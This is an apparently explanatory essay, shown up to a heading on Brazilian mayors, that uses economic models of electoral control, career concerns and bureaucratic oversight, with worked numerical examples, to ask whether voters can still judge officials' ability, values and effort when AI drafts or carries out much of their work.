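# Can elections hold officials accountable when AI produces much of their work?

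## How elections discipline officials, and where AI enters

Electoral accountability is the power of voters to keep or dismiss elected officials based on what they do in office. In *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians*, Fearon (1999) defined accountability more generally. One person is accountable to another if there is an understanding that he must act on the other's behalf and the other can reward or punish him for how he does it. Economists call the person who acts the agent and the person he acts for the principal. An elected official is the agent of his voters, just as an employee is the agent of his employer.

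Gehlbach (2013), in *Political Agency*, traces this picture to the economic theory of contracts. But voters have far fewer incentives to offer than an employer does. Besley points out in the lecture *Paying Politicians* that performance pay is practically unknown in politics and that the main incentive is re-election. Voters' control over officials therefore depends on one decision, whether to keep or replace them. Voters make it every few years, based on whatever has reached them: laws, speeches, letters from the official's office, and the state of local services.

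Officials and their offices can now delegate part of this work to AI, which means letting an AI system draft, analyse or decide something that goes out in the official's name. Voters could once take a well-argued speech as some evidence that the speaker, or at least somebody he had chosen, could argue well. If every official can get such a speech from a machine in a minute, it is weaker evidence of that ability, and elections may become less effective at holding officials accountable.

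### A mayor and a road

Suppose a town's main road is full of holes. The elected mayor may know how to get it mended but prefer not to spend his evenings on budgets and tenders, or he may give the job to a friend's firm. This problem is called moral hazard. An official may work less, or less honestly, because voters cannot see what he does.

The mayor may also not know how to run a repair programme, or not care about that end of town. Voters could not tell when they elected him and may still be unable to. They may therefore keep a bad official, a problem called adverse selection. In formal models, an official's type is the lasting trait, such as ability or values, that voters care about but cannot see.

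*Accountability and Information in Elections* (Ashworth, Bueno de Mesquita and Friedenberg, 2017) models the quality of a public service, such as a road, as g = f(a, θ) + ε, where g is the quality, a is the official's effort, θ is his type, and ε is luck, such as a hard winter. Voters observe only g. A smooth road may therefore come from a hard-working mayor, a gifted one or a mild winter.

The road is still worth looking at because it is a signal, meaning something voters observe that is more likely from one type of mayor than from another. Suppose half of all possible mayors are able and half are weak, and that able mayors produce a good road 80% of the time and weak mayors 40% of the time. A voter who sees a good road should then put the chance that the mayor is able at 0.40/(0.40 + 0.20), or two in three. After a bad road, the chance falls to one in four. The gap between these chances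 reflects the signal's informativeness, or how far it lets voters distinguish able mayors from weak ones. If both types produced good roads equally often, both chances would stay at one half and the road would be useless as evidence of the mayor's ability.

Voters respond modestly to the condition of roads. Dillon (2015), in *San Diego's streets are bad and have been bad for a while*, reported a study in which the political scientists Craig Burnett and Vladimir Kogan matched pothole complaints to precinct results. Each complaint in the six months before an election lowered the incumbent's vote share in that precinct by about 0.2 percentage points, though all three incumbents in the study won easily. Potholes are also a favourable case for accountability. Justin de Benedictis-Kessner of Harvard Kennedy School analysed nearly 25,000 local elections and surveys from more than 55 cities, and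 found that voters readily connect potholes to city government, while crime and schooling are much harder to attribute to a mayor.

### Two jobs for one vote

An election can help the town in two ways. Through electoral control, it can make officials work harder or behave better while in office, as when the mayor mends the road because he wants another term. Through electoral selection, or screening, it can keep officials with the ability and values voters want and remove the others. *The Federalist* No. 57, written to defend the proposed US Constitution, already held that a constitution should first find rulers with "most wisdom to discern, and most virtue to pursue, the common good", and then take precautions to keep them virtuous.

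The effects of incentive and selection can both be measured, at least roughly, because many American states bar their governors from running again after one or two terms. *Disentangling Accountability and Competence in Elections* (Alt, Bueno de Mesquita and Rose, 2011) compared governors in the same term, some of whom could run again and some of whom could not. Those governors had survived the same number of elections, so a difference in performance should come from the incentive to win re-election. The paper also compared governors in different terms who had the same eligibility to run again, and so the same incentive, but had survived different numbers of elections. Economic growth was higher, and taxes, spending and borrowing costs were lower, both under governors who could run again and under those whom voters had already re-elected. The two effects were of similar size. The comparison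 across terms mixes selection with experience, since a second-term governor has also had four years to learn the job.

Aruoba, Drazen and Vlaicu (2019), in *A Structural Model of Electoral Accountability*, fitted a model to governors' approval ratings. In the model, "good" governors always work hard and "bad" ones do so only when it benefits them. They estimate that 52% of governors are good, and that the prospect of a second term leads 27% of the bad ones to work hard in their first. By their estimates, allowing a second term raises voters' welfare by 4.2% compared with a one-term limit, and about two-thirds of that gain comes from control. Approval ratings measure what voters thought of a governor, which is close to what matters for re-election but is not the same as what the governor achieved.

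The bad governors who worked hard in their first term were also harder to spot. Aruoba and colleagues estimate that this imitation cuts the gain from selection by about 30%. Theorists call it pooling when good and bad officials behave alike, so that voters can't tell them apart by their behaviour, and separating when they behave differently and voters can. Most real cases lie in between. Pooling can still benefit voters. In *Is Voter Competence Good for Voters?*, Ashworth and Bueno de Mesquita (2014) describe an extremist who adopts moderate policies to win re-election. Voters get policies they like now but lose the chance to find out what he would do later. AI could create a different kind of pooling, in which weak officials issue work as good as that of able ones without having made the effort.

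An official's type includes two traits that voters screen for. Competence is the ability to get results, and values are what the official wants and whose side he is on. Caselli and Morelli, in a discussion paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, treat competence and honesty as distinct qualities that may not go together. Besley builds his model on values alone, with "congruent" politicians who share the voters' aims and "dissonant" ones who gain privately from departing from them. The distinction matters for AI because competence shows mostly in how well the work turns out, which is the part an AI system can most easily supply, while values show in what an official chooses to do at all. An official who asks an AI system for the best case against a new housing estate reveals much more about his values, if voters learn that he opposed the estate, than one who asks for whatever will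 please most people.

### What officials produce and what voters see of it

*The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat 2005) distinguishes information about what an agent does from information about the results, and shows that the two can affect the agent's conduct in opposite ways. Since so much of elected officials' work is writing, it helps to add the text itself as a third thing voters may see. Which of the three voters can see varies a good deal with what the official produces.

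- A bill is a public text, and voters can look up who sponsored it and how each member voted, which are actions. The outcome, meaning what the law does once in force, arrives late or never. Kao and Ji (2025), in *Puppetmasters or Pawns?*, a study of staff in the US House of Representatives, note that Congress produces over 10,000 bills a year and passes a little over 500.
- A speech gives voters a text and a performance. They can judge the delivery for themselves but not who found the arguments, and a speech seldom has an outcome that anyone could trace to it.
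- A motion, with which a member of a parliament or council asks it to take a decision or state a view, carries its author's name and puts a position on record. Many motions change nothing, so voters have the text and the act of tabling it, and little else.
- A reply to a constituent reaches one reader. If it concerns a lost pension payment, that reader also learns the outcome. The other voters see neither the letter nor the result.
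- An administrative decision, such as a permit, a benefit or the repair of a road, is visible mainly through its outcome, and mainly to the people it touches. They may get a letter with reasons. They rarely learn who weighed the case, or how carefully.

In none of these can voters watch the effort itself. They infer it from the product, as they infer ability and, in part, values.

### Officials have always had help

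Officials have always had help with this work. Presidents have speechwriters, ministers have civil servants, and members of Congress have office staff. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Member Office Operations* lists seven functions common to all congressional member offices, including legislation, mail, casework for constituents and press relations. Staff are not named on bills, but according to Kao and Ji they typically write them, and they also write speeches and answer letters.

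Kao and Ji measured how much staff affect the number of bills an office writes by following roughly 2,800 staffers who moved between House offices from 2016 to 2022. If an office starts writing more bills when a staffer arrives and the staffer's old office writes fewer, the staffer probably made the difference. They found that staff account for at least 40% of the gap in bills written between high-output and low-output offices. A voter who judges a member's diligence by counting bills is therefore already judging the member's staff to a large extent.

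Two further results suggest why voters can still learn about members from work that staff helped produce. First, effective staff and effective members raise each other's output, and offices seem to hire with this in mind. Kao and Ji found very few swaps of staff that would have left both offices better off. The quality of a member's staff is therefore partly evidence about the member. Second, members account for most of the differences in the ideology of bills on the main left-right scale, while staff mainly moderate the extremes within each party. Staff dominate only on less partisan questions, where they account for about 80% of the differences. So on the issues that divide the parties, a bill that someone else drafted still reflects the elected member's values.

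In *Artificial Intelligence and Democracy*, Sandri and Novelli propose treating AI systems and the companies that provide them as agents to whom democratic principals delegate work they cannot fully monitor. On this view, AI lengthens the chain that runs from voters through officials to their staff. But AI may differ from human staff in four ways, each of which affects what voters can infer.

Most obviously, AI lowers the cost of producing work. A House member may employ at most 18 full-time staff on a fixed budget, and the average staffer in Kao and Ji's data earns just under $45,000 a year. An AI system doesn't count toward the staff limit. Once officials can produce another hundred letters or another ten motions for almost nothing, the number they produce is no longer a sign that anybody worked.

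AI also differs from human staff in availability. A gifted legislative director can work for only one member at a time, and an ineffective member may struggle to attract or keep one, but the same AI model can serve every office at once.

AI may also do similar work whoever uses it, though this is the most doubtful of the four. If the draft is equally good whether the official is able or weak, its quality no longer reflects the official's ability. If an able official asks better questions and catches more mistakes, quality still depends partly on ability, and the connection could even grow stronger. In the example of the mayor's road, suppose software that plans repairs leaves the able mayor's chance of a good road at 80% and raises the weak mayor's from 40% to 70%. The overall chance of a good road rises from 60% to 75%. But a voter who sees a good road can now put the chance that the mayor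 is able at only 53%, down from 67%, and so has less basis for deciding whether to keep the mayor.

Finally, human staff leave records that researchers can study. *Partisan Competition and the Decline in Legislative Capacity among Congressional Offices* (2021) used 236,000 quarterly payroll entries, covering 120,000 staff, to show that House members had moved resources from legislation to representational work since the 1990s. AI systems do not appear on payrolls, and although an office's accounts may list a subscription as a software expense, that entry does not link the system to any particular speech. Researchers also cannot repeat Kao and Ji's method, which depends on a helper leaving one office for another. They have to look for AI in the wording of the texts, which is much less certain.

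### Three questions to test

The question of whether elections can still hold officials accountable is too broad to test in a single study, and no known study has tried. It divides into three narrower questions.

1. Does the product still reveal ability? Formal models of effort and competence bear on this, as do studies of hiring and other work in which AI helps strong and weak candidates alike.
2. Does the product still reveal values? The relevant evidence consists of models of screening, research on the information voters use, and measurements of AI text in parliamentary records.
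3. Does re-election still reward effort? Models of incentives bear on this, together with experiments on how people judge officials who use AI and the results of elections after such use, or an automated failure, became public.

AI might hide officials' ability but leave their values visible, because their votes remain public whoever drafts their speeches. Weak electoral control can also still lead to good government eventually. In *Replacement and Reputation*, Kartik, Lipnowski and Pei (2025) prove, for a model without term limits, that if elections cannot keep self-interested politicians working in every period, voters eventually find a good politician and keep him. Their proof assumes that performance depends at least somewhat on whether the politician works. That assumption may fail for output that an AI system can produce unaided.

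## Models of effort and competence when AI does part of the work

In the first formal models of elections as a means of control, all politicians were equally able, and the only question was how voters could make an official work for them. Barro (1973), in *The Control of Politicians*, considered an office-holder who profits from public spending, for instance by overpaying contractors who then contribute to his campaign or promise him a job. Unchecked, he spends more than voters want. The threat of losing the next election restrains him, but Barro found it "only partially effective", even with plenty of rivals. How well it works depends on how much the official can profit from public spending, on his salary and on how often elections are held.

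In Barro's model, voters can see what the official does. In Ferejohn's *Incumbent performance and electoral control* (1986), they see only the product of his effort and his circumstances. The official learns how favourable the circumstances are before deciding how hard to work, and voters re-elect him if the result meets a standard they have set. Exceeding the standard earns him nothing, so he does just enough to meet it or, if circumstances are too bad, no work at all. He gives up and enjoys the office while it lasts if the standard is too high, and keeps his job with little work if it is too low.

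AI would do little harm in a model like Ferejohn's. Suppose a mayor gets software that adds a fixed amount to whatever he produces. If voters keep the same standard for reelection, he works less. If they raise it by the amount the software adds, he works as hard as before and the town keeps the extra output. Voters need a fair idea of how much the software adds, since an overestimate would lead them to set a standard he can't meet. They don't need to know anything about the mayor himself, because any replacement would be exactly like him.

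Ferejohn concluded that voters should hold an official to the same standard in every term. Gieczewski and Li (2023), in *Incumbent performance and electoral control: a comment*, found a mistake in the derivation. The standard for the third term also affects effort in the first and second, because an official works harder for a job he expects to keep. Voters therefore do better by demanding more at first and less later. In the simplest case Gieczewski and Li solve, the official's chance of re-election starts at 50% and rises towards 68%, whereas in Ferejohn's solution it stays at 50%.

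Acharya, Lipnowski and Ramos (2025), in *Political accountability under moral hazard*, reach similar conclusions with a somewhat different model. Under the rules that serve voters best, first-term politicians are among the most vulnerable to losing office and work the hardest, and a good record brings security. An earlier version, *Optimal Political Career Dynamics* (2021), adds differences in ability and assumes that weak politicians always fail, so a single success proves an official able. If an AI system let weak officials succeed at ordinary work, success would no longer prove ability, and voters who reward first-term success with later leniency could give a weak official a long and comfortable career.

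### Working to look able

When politicians differ in ability, voters can no longer enforce every performance standard they might set. As Fearon pointed out, a voter who expects the incumbent to do better than the challenger will want to keep him, even after threatening to vote him out. Politicians then need another reason to work hard. Bengt Holmström's *Managerial Incentive Problems* (1999) offers one in a model of managers whose future pay depends on how able employers think they are. Heinsalu's *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"* (2018) corrected some of the mathematics and left the conclusions essentially unchanged. Economists call Holmström's model a career-concerns model, and political scientists have long used it to study elections.

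In Holmström's model, a manager's output depends on his ability, effort and luck. Nobody knows his ability, including him, and only he sees his effort. Suppose the manager is a mayor, and voters expect him to work hard enough to repair ten streets a year if his ability and luck are average. He repairs twelve, and they attribute the two extra streets partly to ability and partly to luck. If he had secretly taken Fridays off and repaired two fewer streets, voters would have seen ten and concluded that he was of average ability. They can't tell a lack of effort from a lack of ability, so he has to put in the effort they expect to avoid looking less able than he is.

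The mayor's hard work doesn't fool voters, because they already assume he will make the expected effort when they judge ten streets to be an average result. On balance, the work doesn't improve his reputation. He does it because stopping would hurt his reputation, and the town gets its streets mended.

The incentive depends on the link between output and ability. If mended streets were not evidence of who would make a good mayor next term, voters looking ahead would have no reason to reward the mayor for them, and the mayor would have no reason to mend them. By weakening this link, AI could damage electoral control as well as electoral selection.

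### When harder work makes ability less visible

Ashworth and colleagues built a two-term election model on Holmström's idea. An incumbent is either able or weak and doesn't know which. He chooses his effort, a. As with the mayor's road, voters see only the output, g = f(a, θ) + ε, where θ is his ability and ε is random noise. They then decide whether to replace him with a challenger. Whoever wins faces no further election and makes the least possible effort, so only ability matters to voters when they choose.

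A voter who knows how much effort to expect can work out how likely the observed output, g, would be from an able incumbent and from a weak one. He uses this to estimate the chance that the incumbent is able, and keeps the incumbent if that chance is higher than the challenger's. Higher output always raises the incumbent's chance, so the voter keeps the incumbent when g is above a threshold. If the two candidates looked equally promising beforehand and good luck is as likely as bad, the threshold is halfway between what an able and a weak official would produce at the expected effort.

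How much the voter learns depends on how large the gap between an able and a weak official's output is relative to luck. At effort a, this gap is D = f(a, able) − f(a, weak). Effort and ability are complements if D grows as effort rises, and substitutes if D shrinks. Ashworth and colleagues give the example of a legislator working on a bill. When he puts in little time, an extra hour is worth more from an expert, who can refine the substance, than from a novice, who has to learn the basics, so effort and ability are complements. When he already puts in a lot of time, an extra hour is worth more from the novice, who has reached the substance, than from the expert, who has only finishing touches left, so effort and ability are substitutes.

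More effort therefore makes output more informative about ability when the two are complements, and less informative when they are substitutes. The paper proves this using the statistician David Blackwell's strong definition of "informative", under which a more informative signal is better for any decision someone might base on it.

Voters can lose more from worse selection of officials than they gain from the extra work. In one numerical example, 60% of politicians are able and luck has a standard deviation of 1. An able official produces 37 at moderate effort and 39 at high effort, while a weak one produces 35 and 38. Moving to high effort raises average first-term output from 36.2 to 38.6, but it halves the gap between able and weak officials, and the chance of having an able official in the next term falls from 76% to 69%. Over both terms, voters get about 63.7 with moderate effort and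 63.5 with high effort. This result depends on the extreme assumption that, in the last term, an able official produces 36 with minimal effort and a weak one produces nothing. If ability made less difference in that term, voters would prefer high effort.

The paper does not consider AI, but its reasoning extends to anything that changes D, the gap between what able and weak officials produce. With equally promising candidates and normally distributed luck, the chance that the next office-holder is able is π + π(1 − π)[2Φ(D/2) − 1], where π is the share of able politicians and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If half of politicians are able, choosing at random gives a 50% chance of an able official, and seeing ability directly would give 75%. When an able official produces two units more than a weak one, the chance is 67%. If AI narrows the gap to one unit, the chance falls to 60%,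 and at half a unit it falls to 55%. If AI helps able officials more and widens the gap to four units, the chance rises to 74%.

When voters already think better of the incumbent than of the challenger, they forgive some poor output. Narrowing D makes them forgive more, because they can infer less about ability from what he produces. Suppose they give the incumbent a 60% chance of being able and the challenger 40%. A weak incumbent then has a 28% chance of re-election when D is two units and a 91% chance when D is half a unit. Voters are behaving rationally in the second case, but their prior opinion of the incumbent decides the election almost regardless of his output. AI that hides differences in ability would therefore favour incumbents who start with a better reputation than their challengers.

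Expectations can affect officials' effort as much as technology does. Ashworth and colleagues show that, if enough politicians are competent, the same rules and costs can support two different levels of effort, each of which persists because voters and officials expect it. They call a society stuck at the level that serves voters less well an "accountability trap". Two towns with the same software might therefore have mayors who put in different amounts of effort, because everybody in one town assumes that the mayor leaves his work to the software.

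### A worked example

A small example, which comes from none of these papers, separates AI's effects on selection and effort. Let an official's output be

y = λθ + e + m + ε

where θ is ability, e is effort, m is what AI contributes and ε is luck. Ability and luck both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. As in Holmström's model, the official doesn't know his own ability. The number λ is the degree to which ability still shows in the output. It equals 1 without AI, and it falls to 0.5 if AI halves the difference that ability makes.

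From the output they observe, voters subtract the effort they expect and the average contribution they expect from AI. They can't predict AI's contribution, m, exactly, because offices differ in which system they use and how well they use it. The variance of the part they can't predict is v. Informativeness is then the share of the remaining variation in output that comes from ability, λ²/(λ² + v + 1).

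| Case | λ | v | Informativeness | Expected ability of next office-holder | Pull on effort, strict cutoff | Pull on effort, popularity shocks | Gain from selection if ability counts only in work shared with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| AI hides half of ability | 0.5 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| The same, with unpredictable AI | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
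| AI widens differences | 1.5 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.50 |

Suppose voters re-elect an official whose output is above average and otherwise draw a new one at random. A random official has an expected ability of 0. If voters could see ability directly and kept everyone above average, expected ability would be 0.40. When they see only output, it is 0.28 without AI and 0.18 when AI hides half of ability, which is still well above a random draw. Expected ability falls proportionally less than informativeness, which drops from 0.50 to 0.20, because it depends on the square root of informativeness.

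AI's effect on effort depends on how people vote. Under a strict cutoff, voters re-elect the official whenever his output exceeds a threshold. Without AI, a small increase in effort then raises his chance of re-election by 0.28 times that increase. When AI hides half of ability, the figure rises to 0.36, because output falls near the threshold more often and a little extra work is more likely to decide the outcome. Unpredictable AI spreads output out again and lowers the figure to 0.30.

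Most elections also depend on things unrelated to the official's work, such as a national swing or a scandal. If these act as random shocks to popularity, the chance of re-election rises in proportion to the ability that voters infer from output. The incentive for effort is then proportional to λ/(λ² + v + 1), which falls from 0.50 to 0.40 and 0.29 because voters infer less from good work and so reward it less.

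The second rule, with popularity shocks, looks more like real local elections. San Diego's incumbents lost votes gradually as pothole complaints mounted, with no sharp cutoff. If local elections do work this way, AI that hides ability weakens both selection and effort. AI that widens differences is better for selection, but it weakens the incentive for effort under either rule. This happens under a strict cutoff because ability alone decides more contests, and with popularity shocks because an extra unit of output implies a smaller difference in ability.

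### Does the hidden ability still matter?

If AI hides officials' ability because ability no longer makes much difference to their work, voters may not need to see it. That depends on what work officials will have to do in the next term.

Suppose the next office-holder does the same kind of work with the same AI. One unit of ability then adds only λ units to output, so the voters' gain from selection is λ times the expected ability of the next office-holder. Without AI that is the full 0.28. With AI it is half of 0.18, or 0.09, and with unpredictable AI half of 0.15, or about 0.08. Most of this drop reflects the fact that there is less to screen for. With AI, even voters who could see ability directly would gain only 0.20 from choosing on it. A fairer measure of the damage is the difference between what voters get and what they would get if they could see ability. That difference is 0.12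 without AI and 0.11 or 0.12 with it. Voters therefore lose about as much from not seeing ability as they did before, and they also get the AI's average contribution.

Suppose the next term brings a flood or a bankruptcy, and the mayor must decide within hours whose advice to trust. If his ability counts in full here, voters bear the full loss from what AI has hidden about it. That loss is 0.22, or 0.25 with unpredictable AI, about twice what it was before. Voters chose the mayor based on work he shared with AI, but now they need him to act without its help. The more of the crisis AI can also handle, the closer this case is to the previous one.

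Several recent models of academic and professional work make a similar distinction. *Hope, Signals, and Silicon* (2025) considers a professor judging a research assistant. On routine tasks, a low-ability assistant who makes little effort can use AI to match a strong one, which the paper calls "effort laundering". The professor therefore has to weigh routine output separately from output on novel tasks. *Game theory of academic effort and hiring in the age of AI* (2026) separates a candidate's output from his understanding, and predicts that AI can raise routine research output while making it a weaker signal of talent. It assumes that using AI always deprives a person of a chance to build understanding, which is probably too pessimistic for an official who questions the drafts he gets.

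*Performance Manipulation* (2026) gives a reason to think that AI may hide less about ability than it seems to. In the data behind its model, high-ability participants put in roughly twice as much creative effort as low-ability ones, but only slightly more "mechanistic" effort, which needs no private expertise and which AI can readily replace. If AI takes over only the mechanistic part, it removes work that revealed little about ability, so λ in the worked example would stay close to 1. For a legislator, the mechanistic part might be drafting clauses in the proper form, and the creative part finding a compromise that will pass. An employer can set a test that isolates the creative part, but voters see a finished bill that combines both.

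### Why officials can't leave AI alone

An official who wants voters to judge him on his own work will find it hard to avoid using AI. In the example, AI adds an average of one unit to output, equal to one standard deviation of luck, and halves the effect of ability on output. While voters still expect unaided work, an official who quietly starts to use AI raises his chance of re-election from 50% to 81%, and others notice and do the same.

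Voters eventually notice too, and raise the bar by one unit. Officials who use AI are then back at 50%, but an official who doesn't must clear the higher bar with his own work, and his chance falls to 24%. Officials therefore have as strong a reason to keep using AI once it is a requirement as they had to adopt it when it was an advantage. This is the same trap as in Holmström's model, where the mayor must put in the expected effort because voters would read its absence as a lack of ability, as they now also read the absence of AI.

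This could change if officials know their own ability. The very best may then do better alone, because AI in the example adds a unit of output but makes their talent show less. Only officials more than two standard deviations above average, about 2% of them, would do better this way. It could also change if an official can prove he worked unaided, so that voters apply a different standard to him. That depends on disclosure rules and on whether anyone can check that they are followed.

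The higher bar comes with one more unit of output, which benefits the town. It would be pure waste if officials were merely competing to look good. But voters have to estimate the increase correctly and keep revising their estimate as the AI systems improve. If their estimate falls behind, officials can work less and still meet the bar, as in Ferejohn's model.

### What AI does to the cost of effort

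So far AI has added to output without changing what effort costs the official. Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, study the case in which it makes work easier, and easier to different degrees. Passable work becomes much cheaper to produce, they argue, while careful and reliable work becomes only a little cheaper. An employer in their model can pay for good results but can't observe effort. A worker who makes a high effort always succeeds, and one who makes a low effort succeeds with probability q. To make high effort worthwhile, the employer must pay at least

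(cost of high effort − cost of low effort) / (1 − q)

for a good result. AI widens the difference between the two costs, so this payment rises. Some employers respond by giving up on high effort and redesigning the job around passable work at low pay. That can leave the worker worse off, and in some cases the firm as well.

Elections make the problem harder because the only reward voters can offer is re-election, and they can't increase its value. Suppose re-election is worth 10 units of effort to a mayor. Careful work takes 7 units and guarantees re-election, while passable work takes 3 and gets him re-elected half the time. Passable work saves him 4 units but gives up a 50% chance of something worth 10, or 5 units, so he works carefully. Then AI reduces the effort to 6 units for careful work and 0.5 for passable work. Passable work now saves him 5.5 units, so he stops working carefully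 even though careful work has become easier. An employer in this position could raise the bonus from 8 to 11. Voters could restore the mayor's effort only by becoming harder to satisfy. If passable work got him re-elected 40% of the time, choosing it would lose him 6 units, and he would work carefully again. But voters would have to tell passable work from careful work, and the difference may not show in a fluent letter or report.

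Employers in Fahn and colleagues' account also cannot simply refuse the technology when it harms them, because workers can use it without telling them. Fahn and colleagues cite a survey in which only about 40% of firms had bought official subscriptions to language models, while employees in over 90% were using personal AI tools for work. Voters can observe an official's work much less closely than an employer can observe a worker's.

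The model in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026), by Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, also leads to lower effort, but it doesn't distinguish careful from passable work. Skill, effort and AI assistance add up to a total, and each extra unit of that total is worth less than the one before. A person works until another hour is no longer worth the trouble, so more AI replaces effort one for one until no effort remains. As long as both still put in some effort, skilled and unskilled people produce the same amount, because the skilled ones stop sooner. Voters can't see how early someone stops, so they can't tell who is more skilled.

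In the simplest version of the model, more AI never lowers output. Aouad and colleagues then add two features that can change this result. People learn by doing, so those who rely on AI build less skill. AI also sometimes fails, and people who have cut back their own effort then produce less. Under certain conditions, a more proficient system that fails just as often as the old one lowers average output because people rely on it more. Learning matters for elected officials too, since a governor who spent his first term approving drafts may start his second knowing less about the job. These results assume that AI and human effort substitute for each other, and they may not hold where AI makes a skilled official's effort more productive.

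Cetemen and Ozdenoren (2026), in *AI and the Market for Signals*, reach the more hopeful conclusion that employers can still learn every worker's ability. Workers in their model know their own ability, and can buy AI output and pass it off as their own. Even before AI, abler workers work harder than they would like, to stay ahead of those just below them. When AI arrives, workers of middling ability add AI output to their own work, and the least able buy all their output if the price is low enough. The ablest buy none, but the purchases of those below them raise the standard they must reach, so they work harder than before unless AI is very cheap.

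This favorable result depends on how employers pay. When a worker shows more output, the wage rises by exactly what the extra output costs to buy. Workers who buy output therefore neither gain nor lose by showing slightly more or less of it. Cetemen and Ozdenoren select the outcome in which each type of worker shows a different amount, and they argue that this choice is robust. But the model also allows outcomes in which groups of workers show the same amount and employers can't tell them apart.

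An election offers much less room for such sorting. An official either wins or loses, so output far above the bar for winning brings no more electoral reward than output just above it. Every official who can afford to reach the bar has a reason to buy enough AI help to do so, but little reason to go further. The price of AI also matters. In Cetemen and Ozdenoren's model, effort falls to zero as that price approaches zero, and it is already close to zero for a speech or a reply to a constituent.

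## What models with bureaucrats suggest about AI

In the models of effort and competence, an official does the work himself, with or without a machine. But other people carry out much of what voters judge him on. A mayor finds the money for a road, and engineers and clerks he may never have met get it built. Voters see whether the road gets built and have to decide what to conclude from that about the mayor.

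Of the people and institutions that theorists of elections have studied, bureaucrats are the most similar to AI systems that carry out an official's policy, such as software that drafts a town's tenders or schedules its repairs. Both act on the politician's behalf and out of voters' sight, and how well they do so can depend on whether the politician checks their work. Theorists disagree about whether bureaucrats' involvement makes it harder for voters to judge the politician, and their reasons also apply to AI.

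### A mayor, a bureaucrat and a budget

*Bureaucratic Quality and Electoral Accountability* (Slough 2024) models a politician, a bureaucrat and a voter over two terms. In each term, the politician has a budget of 1, which he can spend on a public good, such as a road, or keep for himself. If he funds the road, the chance that the bureaucrat gets it built equals the bureaucrat's effort, e. A finished road is worth q, which represents the quality of the bureaucracy. If the bureaucrat fails, the money is lost.

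Politicians differ in how closely they supervise. The intensity of their oversight, θ, is high for an able politician and low for a weak one. The bureaucrat's payoff, apart from his wage, is

−θ(1 − e) − e²/2

where the first part is what he suffers for slacking under supervision and the second is what the effort costs him. A little more effort saves him θ and costs him e, so he works until e = θ. Under a politician whose oversight is 0.8, a funded road appears 80% of the time, and under one whose oversight is 0.4 it appears 40% of the time.

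A politician in his last term has no election left to win, but able and weak politicians both value roads as well as money. Funding the road is worth qθ to him on average, where q is the bureaucracy's quality and θ is his oversight, and keeping the budget is worth 1. He therefore funds the road only if qθ is at least 1. Even an able politician, with oversight of 0.8, pockets the money if quality is below 1.25, and a weak one, with oversight of 0.4, does so if it is below 2.5.

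In the first term, a weak politician may fund the road earlier than that, because a finished road makes him look able. How much earlier depends on how many voters notice the road and how much other things affect the election. The table applies Slough's formulas to a case in which half of politicians are able, every voter sees the result, and everything else about the incumbent can help or hurt him by up to 3 units, where a road is worth q units.

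| Quality, q | Able politician | Weak politician | Belief that he is able, after a road | After no road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.25 | Keeps the money | Keeps the money | No roads appear | 0.50 |
| 1.25 to 2.25 | Invests in both terms | Keeps the money | 1.00 | 0.17 |
| 2.25 to 2.37 | Invests in both terms | Sometimes invests in the first term, never in the second | 1.00 falling to 0.67 | 0.17 rising to 0.25 |
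| 2.37 to 2.50 | Invests in both terms | Invests in the first term only | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| Above 2.50 | Invests in both terms | Invests in both terms | 0.67 | 0.25 |

When quality is very low, no politician would build a road, so voters can't tell able politicians from weak ones and lose nothing by not knowing. At moderate quality, only able politicians build, so a finished road proves that the mayor is able. As quality rises further, weak politicians begin to build roads in their first term to look able, then keep the money in their second. Voters foresee this, which gives them a reason to prefer a newcomer who still has an election to win. When quality is very high, both types build because roads are such good value, and elections are no longer needed to make them do it.

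Voters can still distinguish the types when both invest, because oversight affects whether the road gets finished. The chances of finishing it are 80% and 40%, as in the first example of the mayor's road, so a success again raises voters' belief that the mayor is able from 0.50 to 0.67, and a failure lowers it to 0.25.

Slough also considers the case where voters see the politician's conduct (whether he funded the road) instead of the outcome. At moderate quality, conduct is better evidence, because funding the road shows that he is able and not funding it shows that he is weak, whereas an able politician's road may fail to appear through bad luck. At high quality, voters learn nothing from conduct, since both types fund the road and the belief stays at 0.5. A weak politician also starts imitating an able one at a lower quality when voters see conduct, because he gets credit for funding a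 road even if it never appears. In the example, he starts at a quality of about 1.9, compared with 2.25 when voters see outcomes.

### Putting AI in the bureaucrat's place

Slough does not discuss AI, so applying the model to AI goes beyond the paper. AI could enter the model in two quite different ways.

AI could act like a better bureaucracy, raising q and leaving the mayor's oversight as important as before. The town then moves down the table. If it starts at the top, where the administration is so poor that no mayor funds a road, better tools might make roads worth funding for able mayors and so let voters tell them from weak ones. If it starts at moderate quality, weak mayors begin to invest too. The share of towns that get a road rises from 40% to 60%, but a finished road becomes weaker evidence that the mayor is able. Voters who see one now put the probability at 0.67, whereas before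 they were certain.

AI could instead make delivery nearly independent of oversight. Suppose a funded road now appears 95% of the time under an able mayor and 90% of the time under a weak one. Both types will invest as soon as quality exceeds 1.11, so voters hardly need elections to get the money spent properly. But a success raises voters' belief that the mayor is able only from 0.50 to 0.51, while a failure lowers it to 0.33. If voters keep mayors who succeed and replace those who fail with a random draw, the chance that the next mayor is able falls from 60% to 51%, close to the 50% they would get by choosing every mayor at random.

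Most of what voters can still learn comes from failures. These figures could result if the AI gets 80% of jobs right on its own, an able mayor catches three-quarters of its errors, and a weak one catches half. If the AI improves to 98%, a success becomes almost worthless as evidence. A failure still moves voters' belief that they have an able mayor to 0.33, because a weak mayor is still twice as likely as an able one to miss an error. But failures become very rare, happening 0.5% of the time under an able mayor and 1% under a weak one, so in most terms voters would see none. This assumes that mayors keep checking as the AI improves. If able mayors relax, voters learn less even from failures.

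The two cases differ in whether oversight and the quality of the help an official gets are complements or substitutes. In Slough's model they are complements, because a good bureaucracy helps most when the mayor supervises it well. That model would fit an AI system that needs clear instructions and careful checking, but not one that produces sound work no matter who uses it.

### Brazilian mayors

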